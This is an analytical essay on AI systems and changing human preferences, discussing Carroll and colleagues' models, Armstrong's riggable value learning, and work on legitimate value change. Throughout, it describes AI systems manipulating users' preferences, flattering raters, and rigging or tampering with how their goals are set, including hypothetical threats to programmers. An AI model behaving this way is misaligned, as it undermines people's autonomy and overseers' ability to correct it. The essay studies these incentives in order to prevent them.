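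Defenders of the view also have to say when a preference must be held to count. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now, but he probably won't at ninety. His later preferences seem to matter more, since he will be ninety when he takes the trip. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando's pension scheme offers to send a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants this now, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children, and he can't reverse the decision. Many people would hesitate to say that Fernando's later preference should decide just because it comes later.

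Fernando's case resembles one from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals signs away the land he will inherit, and makes his wife promise not to release him from the commitment even if he later begs her to. If he does, she is in much the same position as Alice's assistant.

### A model of changing preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it, usually on a task described as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states S that the world can be in, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The system looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the *horizon*.

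Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of "cognitive states" the person can be in, and call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) now gives the probability of the world's next state and the person's next cognitive state together, so an action can change both.

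This allows each version of a person to score events that happen to another version. For example, a woman can have one view when sober and another when drunk about what the barman should offer her when she is drunk. A policy is optimal for θ if it earns the highest expected total of R_θ over all H steps, whatever cognitive states she passes through. The situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal for every cognitive state she could reach.

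Someone then has to choose a rule that gives each whole history a single score. Carroll and colleagues prove that, with such a rule, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process again, which standard methods can handle. Treating her cognitive state as another fact about the world doesn't avoid the choice. If the reward at each step depends on her cognitive state at that step, the designer has already decided that current preferences count.

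### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and he goes back to his natural state when the system does nothing. These are the scores he gives to each action, using the pay-offs that Carroll and colleagues spell out for a mathematically identical example:

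| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even when he would enjoy them, while converted Bob always wants to see them. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises "real-time reward", which adds up the scores Bob gives at each step according to his cognitive state θ_t at that step:

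U_RT = sum over t of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1).

Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100(H − 2).

| Steps | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to convert him. (An appendix table in the paper puts the change at two steps, but these pay-offs don't support that.)

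A defender of real-time reward could accept this result and say that if converted Bob really does get 100 from each theory, perhaps conversion is good for him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this puts the two Bobs' scores on one scale, which needs an argument. The defender might also say that if natural Bob hated the prospect enough, he would have given conversion a penalty large enough to prevent it. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could raise his penalty again, and this would go on indefinitely.

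The result in another of their examples is harder to defend. An ordinary self rates inaction 5 and influence 0, while an influenced self rates inaction 25 and influence 20. Both would rather the system did nothing at every step. Over three steps, inaction earns a real-time reward of 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore overrides the preference both selves share, because the influenced self rates both actions higher.

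The mathematically identical example replaces Bob's conspiracy theories with exercise. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to work out. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once she has more energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues accept in principle the objection that the model should include whatever makes the cases different, but they think nobody could collect all the relevant information in practice.

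### The reluctant poet, and lock-in

The system would leave Bob alone if it maximised "initial reward", which scores every step by the preferences he had at the start. This seems to remove any reason to change him, since his new preferences would not affect the score.

Deciding by a person's initial preferences doesn't always work, as a case adapted from Parfit shows. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life and rate it at −10 per step. By his initial preferences, the assistant should make him a poet and keep encouraging him for ever, even though he will no longer have those preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that the result is the same however unhappy the later self is.

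This example counts less against the view than Bob's does. The man knew that poetry might make him miserable and wanted it anyway, and it isn't obvious that he was wrong to care about something besides his own happiness. The objection is stronger if he no longer thinks the poems are worth the misery, because the assistant would still ignore his new judgement.

Initial reward can also lead to *lock-in*, where a system keeps a person at one set of preferences and blocks changes she might rightly make. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will steer him back to those beliefs whenever he starts to recover. A therapy chatbot that learned its user's preferences while he approved of his own unhealthy thoughts might encourage them, even if he would otherwise have questioned them. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, since by then he may just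 repeat the ones the system has preserved.

Maximising real-time reward and maximising initial reward can fail in opposite ways in the same setting. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping someone play a cooking game in which each dish needs three onions and one plate. Doing a job makes her enjoy it more. She can get more enjoyment from liking onion delivery than from liking plate delivery, because there are more onions to deliver, so a robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until she takes up onions. If she starts out caring only about plates, a robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to stop her from delivering even one onion, in case she comes to like it.

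### Longer and shorter horizons

In Bob's case, conversion was worthwhile only with a planning horizon of at least three steps, so a designer might try to prevent influence by shortening the horizon. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues supports this idea. It applies when a person has two possible reward functions, the effects of actions are certain, and the change from the first function to the second is irreversible. If, after the change, some policy earns a higher long-run average real-time reward than any policy that never changes her, then every policy that maximises real-time reward over a sufficiently long horizon changes her.

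The proof relies on the loss from changing her being fixed while the gain grows with every step. If changing her loses 1,000 points and her new self gives half a point more per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 2,000 steps. Bob falls outside the theorem because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies to him. The extra half point needn't mean that the person is better off, since her new self may only be easier to please.

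Short horizons also have problems. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that optimizes only one step ahead counts the click and not the lost trust, so it recommends clickbait. With a longer horizon, the lost trust counts too, and the system stops. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a system with a longer horizon may also learn to make its users addicted.

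In another of their examples, influence yields more total reward than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

A designer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create a new incentive.

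It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. A recommender may choose one video at a time but pick the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Its developers then retrain it on the resulting sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this process with accurate enough predictions leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning with a long horizon.

### Eight objectives

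Since changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem, the paper compares eight rules for choosing whose preferences to use when scoring each step. In the table, Bob starts in his natural state and the poet starts with his ambition. If Diana starts out tired, her results are the same as Bob's.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Poet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that step | Convert | Leave alone | Rewards turning people into selves who give higher scores |
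| Final | Those the person has at the end | Convert | Push, then stop at the last step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those the person has at the start | Leave alone | Push | Lock-in, and later selves who hate the result |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing | Leave alone | Push | Can't count improvements beyond that, and can still favour influence |
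| Constrained real-time | Real-time, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Leave alone | Leave alone | Forbids welcome changes too |
| Myopic | Those the person has now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait, and a less useful system |
| Privileged | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Designers have to choose it, and serving it can change the person into someone else |
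| Pareto | All the sets the person could come to have | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

Using final reward is plausible because people are often better at judging an experience once it is over. But it gives the system the most freedom. Even with a horizon of a single step, it favours converting Bob, because only converted Bob's score of 100 counts. More strangely, the assistant keeps the poet writing until the last step and then stops, presumably so that he regains his old ambition in time to approve of all his years as a poet.

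Privileged reward covers any proposal that picks one set of preferences as correct, including coherent extrapolated volition. Such a proposal works well if its designers choose well, but they can no longer claim to serve whatever the person happens to prefer.

The Pareto rule is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among those policies, the system picks one that can't be improved for one possible self without making things worse for another. The rule never compares one self's scores with another's, so it doesn't need a common scale. It also permits some influence. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they and the present Taylor all think either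 is better than staying stuck. The system may therefore encourage either one.

The Pareto rule generalises a test for nudges that Pettigrew proposed in 2022. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left her better off. Alice's assistant passes that test. Pettigrew's test requires the person to approve of the nudge both before and after it. The Pareto rule requires the approval of all the selves that the system could produce.

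The rule gives a veto to many possible people. If the system could turn Bob into someone who hated any help, that possible Bob could block a policy that the actual Bob would welcome. A more persuasive system can produce more kinds of people, so the rule would permit it to do less. This may be reassuring for safety, but the objections would come from people who will probably never exist. In most of the paper's examples, the rule permits only inaction.

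### Compared with doing nothing

Several of these objectives rely on an *inaction baseline*, which is how the person's preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences someone if it makes their preferences develop any differently from this baseline. The definition includes accidental side effects because a change in preferences can be just as harmful when training didn't reward it.

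For a chatbot, doing nothing might mean staying silent, but a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a system based on users' votes would probably show it by default, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default instead, switching to news would count as influence.

The baseline may also be bad. If Bob's friends are already turning him into a conspiracy theorist, an objective that protects the way his preferences would develop without the system will protect that conversion. Measuring a policy's benefits against inaction has the same problem. If doing nothing would be terrible, a policy can be better than doing nothing by every self's standards and still be poor.

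Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define but argue that the idea is still useful for theory. They recommend more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define. Others have also kept the idea, including Kanwal and Tran, who used it in 2026 for their limit on influence.

### Which objectives existing methods resemble

Few developers choose one of these eight objectives on purpose, so Carroll and colleagues work out which ones existing training methods resemble. They describe this part of the paper as informal.

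Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning usually use clicks or viewing time as the reward. Users click according to what they want at that moment, so this method resembles real-time reward. Many recommenders in use optimize only one step ahead, which is closer to myopic reward. Learning what a user wants and then training a chatbot on long simulated conversations to provide it would resemble initial reward. Methods that try to correct for people's cognitive biases resemble privileged reward, because they treat one set of preferences as the real one.

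The usual way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, could fit more than one row. People read a chatbot's replies and say which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce replies they would choose. The method resembles final reward if each word or part of a word counts as a step, because the reader judges the reply after the last step, but it resembles myopic reward if each whole reply counts as a step. The training is the same either way, so the label depends partly on how one describes it.

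Either way, the chatbot has an incentive to win over the reader. Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain why chatbots flatter people and agree with them too readily. However, the readers who give the ratings are often not the people who later use the chatbot. Training directly rewards influence on the raters, and this influence may or may not carry over to users.

The comparisons also assume that the system can tell a person's cognitive state from what it observes, that everyone changes in the same way in the same circumstances, and that the training covers enough kinds of people. When these assumptions fail, the system learns from a mixture of people in different cognitive states. Carroll and colleagues compare the result to a privileged reward that nobody chose, and see little reason to expect it to strike the right balance.

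### Weighing a person's selves

Philosophers have mostly discussed changing preferences as a problem for people making their own decisions. Parfit described a "present-aim theory", on which it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to later ones. This is close to initial reward, and on this theory it would be rational for Erik to book his rollercoaster.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. Suppose she would rate the two lives like this:

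| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | **4** | 7 |
| If she stays single | 8 | **5** |

Bykvist argues that how she feels about a life counts only while she is leading it. We should therefore compare the two numbers in bold, and she should stay single, by 5 to 4, even though she will then wish she had married.

This is a sensible approach for the woman deciding about marriage, who will have regrets whatever she does and has no suitor who can set her future ratings. In Bob's case, however, it favours conversion, because a converted life is worth 100 per step and a natural life only 10. Carroll and colleagues point out that the approach requires us to trust the future self's judgement, which is doubtful if someone else may have shaped it.

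What the ratings measure is also a problem. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that a view risks incoherence if it lets preferences determine what is better for a person while desires determine what is good for her. For example, a person's preferences might make single life better for her if she marries and married life better for her if she stays single.

Pettigrew came to the subject because he couldn't decide whether to adopt a child. He knew that becoming a parent might change his values, perhaps in ways that would suit him to being one. So he treated himself as he would a group, made up of his past, present and future selves, who have different values. He takes a weighted average of what those selves value and chooses the option that scores highest on it.

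In one of Pettigrew's cases, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values self-direction slightly too much to enjoy police work, but she knows that joining the police would probably make her value conformity more. He supposes that police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

To see what the weights do, suppose she rates conservation at 7 and police work at 3, and would rate police work at 8 once her values had changed. Conservation leaves her values alone, so all her selves in that career give it 7. If w is the weight on the self who dislikes police work, the average for police work is

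3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w.

Police work scores higher than conservation's 7 only if w, the weight given to her present self, is less than 0.2. If her values change after the first year of a ten-year career and every year counts equally, w is 0.1 and police work scores 7.5. If her present self gets half the weight, police work scores 5.5 and she should choose conservation.

Aneri's career therefore depends on the weights, and if each year counts equally, the weights depend on how quickly her values change. If the change took five years, w would be 0.5 and conservation would score higher. A training programme that changed its recruits faster would raise its own score, because Aneri would spend more of her years approving of it. An AI system that maximised the average would have the same incentive to change her values early and keep them changed.

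Giving her present self a fixed share of the weight would limit this. But if that share were large enough, her present values would outweigh any change, including one that was good for her, which would be close to lock-in. It isn't clear that any share in between is neutral. The average also puts her present 7 and her future 8 on a common scale, which raises the same question as μ did.

Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's approach is a real advance on the claim that nobody can choose rationally when the choice will change their values. But they worry that someone who reconsiders the weights at every decision may keep abandoning her plans. They also worry that the weights may count some things twice, since natural Bob's scores already seem to reflect how little he values the prospect of being a happy conspiracy theorist.

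### Preferences about changing

Pettigrew also describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. Giang would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does, and he feels sure he would if he spent more time with her.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express a wish like this directly. Its reward functions score actions and events in the world, so a preference about influence appears only in the score for the action that has the influence. Natural Bob's −100, for example, could mean that he finds conspiracy theories tedious or that he is horrified at the thought of believing them. In the first case, he might not mind becoming someone who enjoyed them.

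They suggest letting reward functions score the change from one reward function to another. Giang could then give a high score to becoming more like Gail and a low score to losing his seriousness altogether. Natural Bob could give a low score to conversion itself and, once converted, an equally low score to changing back.

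## The view that influence should be limited instead

Natural Bob can object to the way a system converts him even if he doesn't know what he ought to believe about conspiracies. If nobody can say which preferences are correct, perhaps designers should stop looking for them and instead make rules about how a system may affect people.

People already rely on rules like this. A government gets its authority from a fairly run election, even if the voters chose badly. A surgeon needs a patient's consent whether or not the operation is a good idea.

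The strongest argument for limits is that each of the other views depends on a choice that some reasonable people will reject. Following meta-preferences requires choosing a scale for comparing their strengths, following reflection requires choosing a procedure for it, and following actual preferences requires choosing the time at which they count. People who disagree about all of these choices can still agree that Alice's assistant shouldn't lie to her or hide what it is doing. That rule protects both Initial Alice and Final Alice. It also helps if everyone is wrong about values, because people who haven't been tricked or trapped can still notice a mistake and change course.

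In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users. They wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias, though they disagreed about the direction of the bias.

Designers could limit how a system learns what to value, how a person's values change, or what the system may do in its role.

### Removing the motive to steer

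A system that learns values already has some values while it learns new ones. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that these existing values can give it a reason to interfere with how it is taught. If it learns by asking people questions, it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or phrase the question to get the answer it wants. In an extreme case, it could threaten them, or take over the communication channel and send itself that answer.

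Armstrong's example borrows from a comedy sketch by Eddie Izzard. An agent (a system that picks whatever action has the highest expected score) can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns a 50% chance to each of two reward functions, one that gives a point per cake and one that gives a point per death. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because their expected score is 1.5 and the cake's is 0.5.

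| Answer the agent expects | Values it uses to score what it will do after asking | Score if it asks | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, with equal chance | Its present half-and-half values | 1 | **1.5** |
| Either, with equal chance | The values it will have by then | **2** | 1.5 |
| "Cake" | The values it will have by then | 1 | **1.5** |

In the top row, the agent scores its later actions by its present values. A cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth their average, 1, and the agent avoids asking. Armstrong treats this as a design mistake. If the agent uses the values it will have when it acts, a cake is worth 1 and three deaths are worth 3, so asking is worth 2.

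This correction doesn't remove the problem in the bottom row. The agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake", but its values stay evenly split until it hears the answer, so it keeps quiet and kills three people. If the choice were instead between baking three cakes and causing one death, it would give up some of its score to make sure that someone said "cake".

Armstrong's remedy comes from probability theory. If a woman knows that tomorrow's test will convince her that she is ill, she should be convinced today. Likewise, an agent that knows it will come to value only cake should value only cake now. Let P(C(u)) be the probability the agent gives to u being the correct reward function. Then, for every action a,

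expected P(C(u)) after a = P(C(u)) now.

Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can still learn, because an answer it couldn't predict may move the probability from 50% to 0 or 100%. But it can't expect to move the probability in a particular direction.

This condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent will soon learn whether its options are three cakes or one death, or instead one cake or three deaths. It also expects the programmer to say that the right goal is the harder one. Each goal still has a 50% chance of being the right one, so the condition holds, but the agent would rather not hear the programmer's answer, because hearing it lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easier". He says it isn't clear how to build an agent like that, or whether such a strict condition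 would be useful.

His alternative is to compensate the agent for changing its goal. If the agent expects 3 points from the old goal and 1 from the new one, it gets 2 extra points when it switches, so it gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. This "value-change indifference" also means that the agent has no reason to look after the mechanism that lets people correct it, and that it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

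### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give two formal conditions for a good learning process. They describe a process by the probability P(R | h) it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of the agent's actions and observations.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world. There must be a fixed rule q(R | w), which gives the probability of R in each possible world w, such that for every history

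P(R | h) = sum over w of q(R | w) × P(w | h).

P(w | h) is the ordinary probability of w given the evidence. The agent can find out which world it is in, but it cannot change which reward function goes with that world.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change what it will learn on average. Let M(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. From any point k in the history onwards,

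sum over h of P(h | k, π) × M(h)

must be the same for every policy π.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking is easier to do well in, so the child can score 10 on the banker's reward function but only 1 on the doctor's. The same learning process can be good or bad depending on what the child knows about the parents.

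| What the child knows | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable and unriggable |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
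| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they recommend, and the child can learn it by asking either one. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child isn't learning anything by asking, and picks a career by picking which parent to ask.

The process in the middle row is unriggable because the child can't favour banking by choosing whom to ask. It is still influenceable, because no fixed rule q can match the child's conclusion in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In that world, a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking and one who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so q would have to give banking a probability of both 1 and 0.

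An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, because the average reward function depends only on the probabilities of the worlds, which the agent's policy doesn't change. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward functions, and so the same best behaviour.

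The matching process can be strange, though. To reproduce the middle row, the child's reward function must be 1.5 times the banker's minus half the doctor's if both parents say "banker", and half of each if they disagree. After the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, so their average is the banker's reward function. But the first case rewards the child for failing as a doctor, which nobody would suggest doing just because both parents favour banking.

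An unriggable process can also reward bad behaviour. In a chess example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play. The agent normally wants its own side to win, but before the toss it can arrange to want the other side to win. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of wanting white to win either way. The agent chooses the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning. By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process leads to the same behaviour, so even the stricter condition doesn't guarantee a sensible goal.

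Riggable processes can lead to worse choices. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child a point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 9 points for banking is more than 1 for medicine, even though asking the father would have been better under both reward functions.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest making any process uninfluenceable by tying the goal to what would have happened under a fixed policy. Suppose we tell a system to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The system can write the function itself. It would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope if we instead told it to maximise what someone *would* have written had we never switched it on.

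They tested this in a small simulated grid with the two parents, money and a stethoscope on separate squares. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them and went for the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. An agent that aimed at what the mother would have said fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. Its expected score was 5.2, but by the mother's standard it averaged 2.45, while the other agent averaged 5.0.

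The mother's standard counted as correct because the experimenters chose it. If they had chosen the father's, the ordinary agent would have been right to ask him. The method stops an agent from choosing its own teacher, but the designers still have to choose one. They also have to choose in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious drawback for anyone who expects to make mistakes and wants to correct them later.

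Values can still drift when a system has no motive to steer them. In *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, Armstrong says that removing the motive replaces a targeted process with a random walk. Suppose that each day chance moves Alice's tastes one step towards either salad or burgers. Her expected position never changes, but on average she will be about 8 steps from where she started after 100 days, and about 80 steps after 10,000 days. A system that learned her tastes without affecting them could satisfy both conditions and still end up serving values she would once have hated.

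The conditions also protect the system's goal rather than the person. An assistant with the fixed goal of keeping Alice healthy has no reason to tamper with that goal, but it might make her afraid of food if that were the easiest way to achieve it.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The researcher Nora Ammann proposes judging changes in a person's values by how they happen. In her sequence of posts *The Value Change Problem*, she argues that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. Leaving people alone isn't enough to meet the second requirement, because it might deny them help they want in changing.

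Ammann uses "legitimate" roughly as political philosophers do when they ask whether an institution has followed proper procedures. She judges a change in someone's values by the process that led to it rather than by the resulting values, because the change also alters the standard by which the person would judge the result.

She compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel fell asleep at a concert, but he suspects that jazz has something valuable he can't yet hear. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't explain why only Elsa's case seems wrong. A cap on the size of a change, such as the one Kanwal and Tran propose, wouldn't distinguish the two cases either,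 because Daniel and Elsa may have changed by the same amount.

Ammann offers two related criteria, which are how far the person directs the process herself and whether she can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult then undermined her ability to leave.

Daniel's case raises a puzzle about how he could have a reason to pursue something he doesn't yet value. Ammann draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that people can act on an incomplete grasp of some good and come to understand it better by doing so. This is close to the meta-preference of the man who hopes to love opera, but Daniel needn't have decided that he wants the new taste, only that it is worth investigating.

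A third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them many videos about it. Finley had no interest in jazz beforehand, and the company's incentives may have shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's tastes. But nobody forced Finley to watch. Ammann thinks this case has features of both legitimate and illegitimate change. That seems reasonable, though it means the criteria are least clear for a very common kind of AI system.

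One reader objected that people may sensibly choose a change they can't interrupt, just as someone crossing a hanging bridge may be safer if they can't stop halfway. Ammann saw some force in this, but she was wary of excusing such changes on the grounds that an idealised self would approve of them, since a person may have several idealised selves. She accepted that her criteria would rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She thought it better to miss some good changes than to risk much worse ones.

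Antidepressants are harder to judge. They can change what someone cares about, and a severely depressed person may be in no state to direct her treatment. She may also agree to take a drug without knowing about a rare side effect. If legitimacy requires full control and full knowledge, it rules out a good deal of ordinary medicine, and a weaker standard would have to specify how much of each is enough. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education.

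Her workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* makes the same general case, that values can change and that AI systems increasingly affect how they do.

### Norms and roles in place of preferences

People often judge influence by who exerts it. A doctor may urge a patient to stop smoking, but a bank clerk who did the same would be overstepping. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues build on this idea in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences vary too much across times and situations to be the target for a general assistant. In their view, an AI system should instead meet the standards of its role, which for a general assistant are the standards of a good assistant.

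They suggest that a good assistant would admit that it is uncertain about what a person wants, and avoid assuming that her preferences in one situation apply in another. If she faced a hard choice between very different lives, it would help her understand the options without claiming to know which was best. It would respect the values behind her requests, sometimes putting them ahead of the requests, and let those values develop. It would also refuse to harm other people for her.

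Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already work partly in this way. The people who rate a chatbot's replies during training usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or true, not which reply they would most enjoy as users. On this view, the ratings are evidence about a standard, and "alignment with human preferences" is the wrong name for the method.

The standards would come from negotiation among the people affected. Suppose most users would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favour allowing it, but a negotiated standard might give copyright holders a veto. Different systems could follow different standards, so society wouldn't have to agree on one ranking of everything. Where people haven't agreed, a system could follow the norms they probably would have agreed to.

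This is a promising way to settle conflicts between people, but Alice's conflict is with herself. Initial Alice can ask for strict rules about food, and Final Alice can complain about them later, but the two can't negotiate. Other people could set a standard for all dietary assistants, such as always reminding users of an earlier instruction. That would be fairer than letting the company decide, and Alice could know the rule in advance. But it would still reflect other people's view of how much her earlier wish should count.

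Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant allows values to change in acceptable ways and avoids manipulating them. This ideal also assumes the distinction between acceptable change and manipulation, which it needs to explain. Earlier in the same paper, they write that it is "not obvious" how to separate legitimate from illegitimate changes.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the approach to companies, markets and governments. They argue that lists of preferences can't distinguish a value from an addiction, a fad or a response to social pressure. Economists and philosophers have tried to repair preferences by correcting biases, excluding choices made under addiction or consulting meta-preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that these repairs bring in outside norms, because someone has to decide what counts as a bias or as full information.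 They would rather state such assumptions openly.

Their alternative is "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. A model might exclude things people want only as a means to something else, such as money. It might require that a value has guided someone through a real moral situation, that it remains useful from many points of view, or that a new value improves on an old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when each should come first.

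Requiring changes to be improvements could help to judge them. Alice's new attitude to her diet corrects an omission if she has realised that her rules ignored the pleasure of eating with friends, but not if she has stopped worrying only because her assistant kept soothing her. But someone has to judge what was missing. In Armstrong's story about the altruist who ends up protecting rocks, each new self also thought it had corrected an omission.

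Edelman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants considered how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. An AI interviewer asked them what they would pay attention to in such a choice. Someone who began by quoting the Bible might, on reflection, care about whether the girl could talk to a trusted mentor. The participants then judged which values were wiser in that situation, and 89% thought both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen.

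That is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but the interviews' question about mentors may have suggested new values as well as uncovering ones people already had. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an AI system is giving someone real moral help or subtly manipulating them.

### Can anyone define manipulation first?

Ammann's criteria and the ideal of a good assistant both depend on people being able to recognise acceptable influence without first knowing what the person being influenced values. If they can't, a limit on influence has to be defined using one of the other targets, so the view is less independent of those targets than it looks. The formal conditions on learning avoid this problem only by leaving designers to specify a suitable process.

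Armstrong doubts that anyone could define coercion in advance, and the same doubt applies to rules that limit influence. Suppose an assistant must never threaten anyone. If it tells a smoker that she will probably die young unless she quits, it is informing her about her health, but if it says it will stop helping her unless she quits, it is threatening her. Telling her that her children will be disappointed in her may be harder to classify. That depends on whether the claim is true, whether she would want to know, and whether hearing it helps her think or stops her from thinking.

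Limits suited to people may also be too weak for AI systems, as he warned. Under a rule that permitted only relaxed, truthful conversation, a very capable system might consider thousands of true, friendly remarks and make only the few that would change someone's mind. It could follow the rule and still have the influence the rule was meant to prevent. A stricter rule could compensate, but designers would have to know how much influence was too much.

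Steiner raises a different difficulty in *New year, new research agenda post*. Suppose designers assume that nobody can manipulate people, and build a system to earn high ratings. If it deceives users and they rate it highly, its model can explain the ratings only if people love being deceived. To avoid this conclusion, the designers have to say that some ratings don't show what people really want. Steiner writes that "labeling things as manipulation means un-endorsing some of our revealed preferences".

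For example, a user rates a flattering reply 9 and an honest one 6. Calling the flattery manipulative means giving less weight to the 9, and the ratings provide no reason to do that. The designers might say that she wishes she cared less about praise, that she would prefer honesty if she thought about it, or that a decent assistant doesn't flatter people. The first reason appeals to her meta-preferences and the second to her idealised values. Only the third relies on a norm, which someone then has to defend. Steiner concludes that avoiding manipulation is hard without a sophisticated account of what people value.

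One reply is that people recognise clear cases without a complete theory. Almost everyone can see what is wrong with Elsa's cult, even if they disagree about meta-preferences, reflection and jazz. Courts likewise decide whether someone signed a contract under duress without working out everything she values. A system could avoid the clear cases and be careful near the boundary. This is a good answer to the claim that limits are useless until philosophers agree. It is less helpful with a persuasive system that influences people in ways nobody has seen before, because our sense of what is clear comes from experience with other people.

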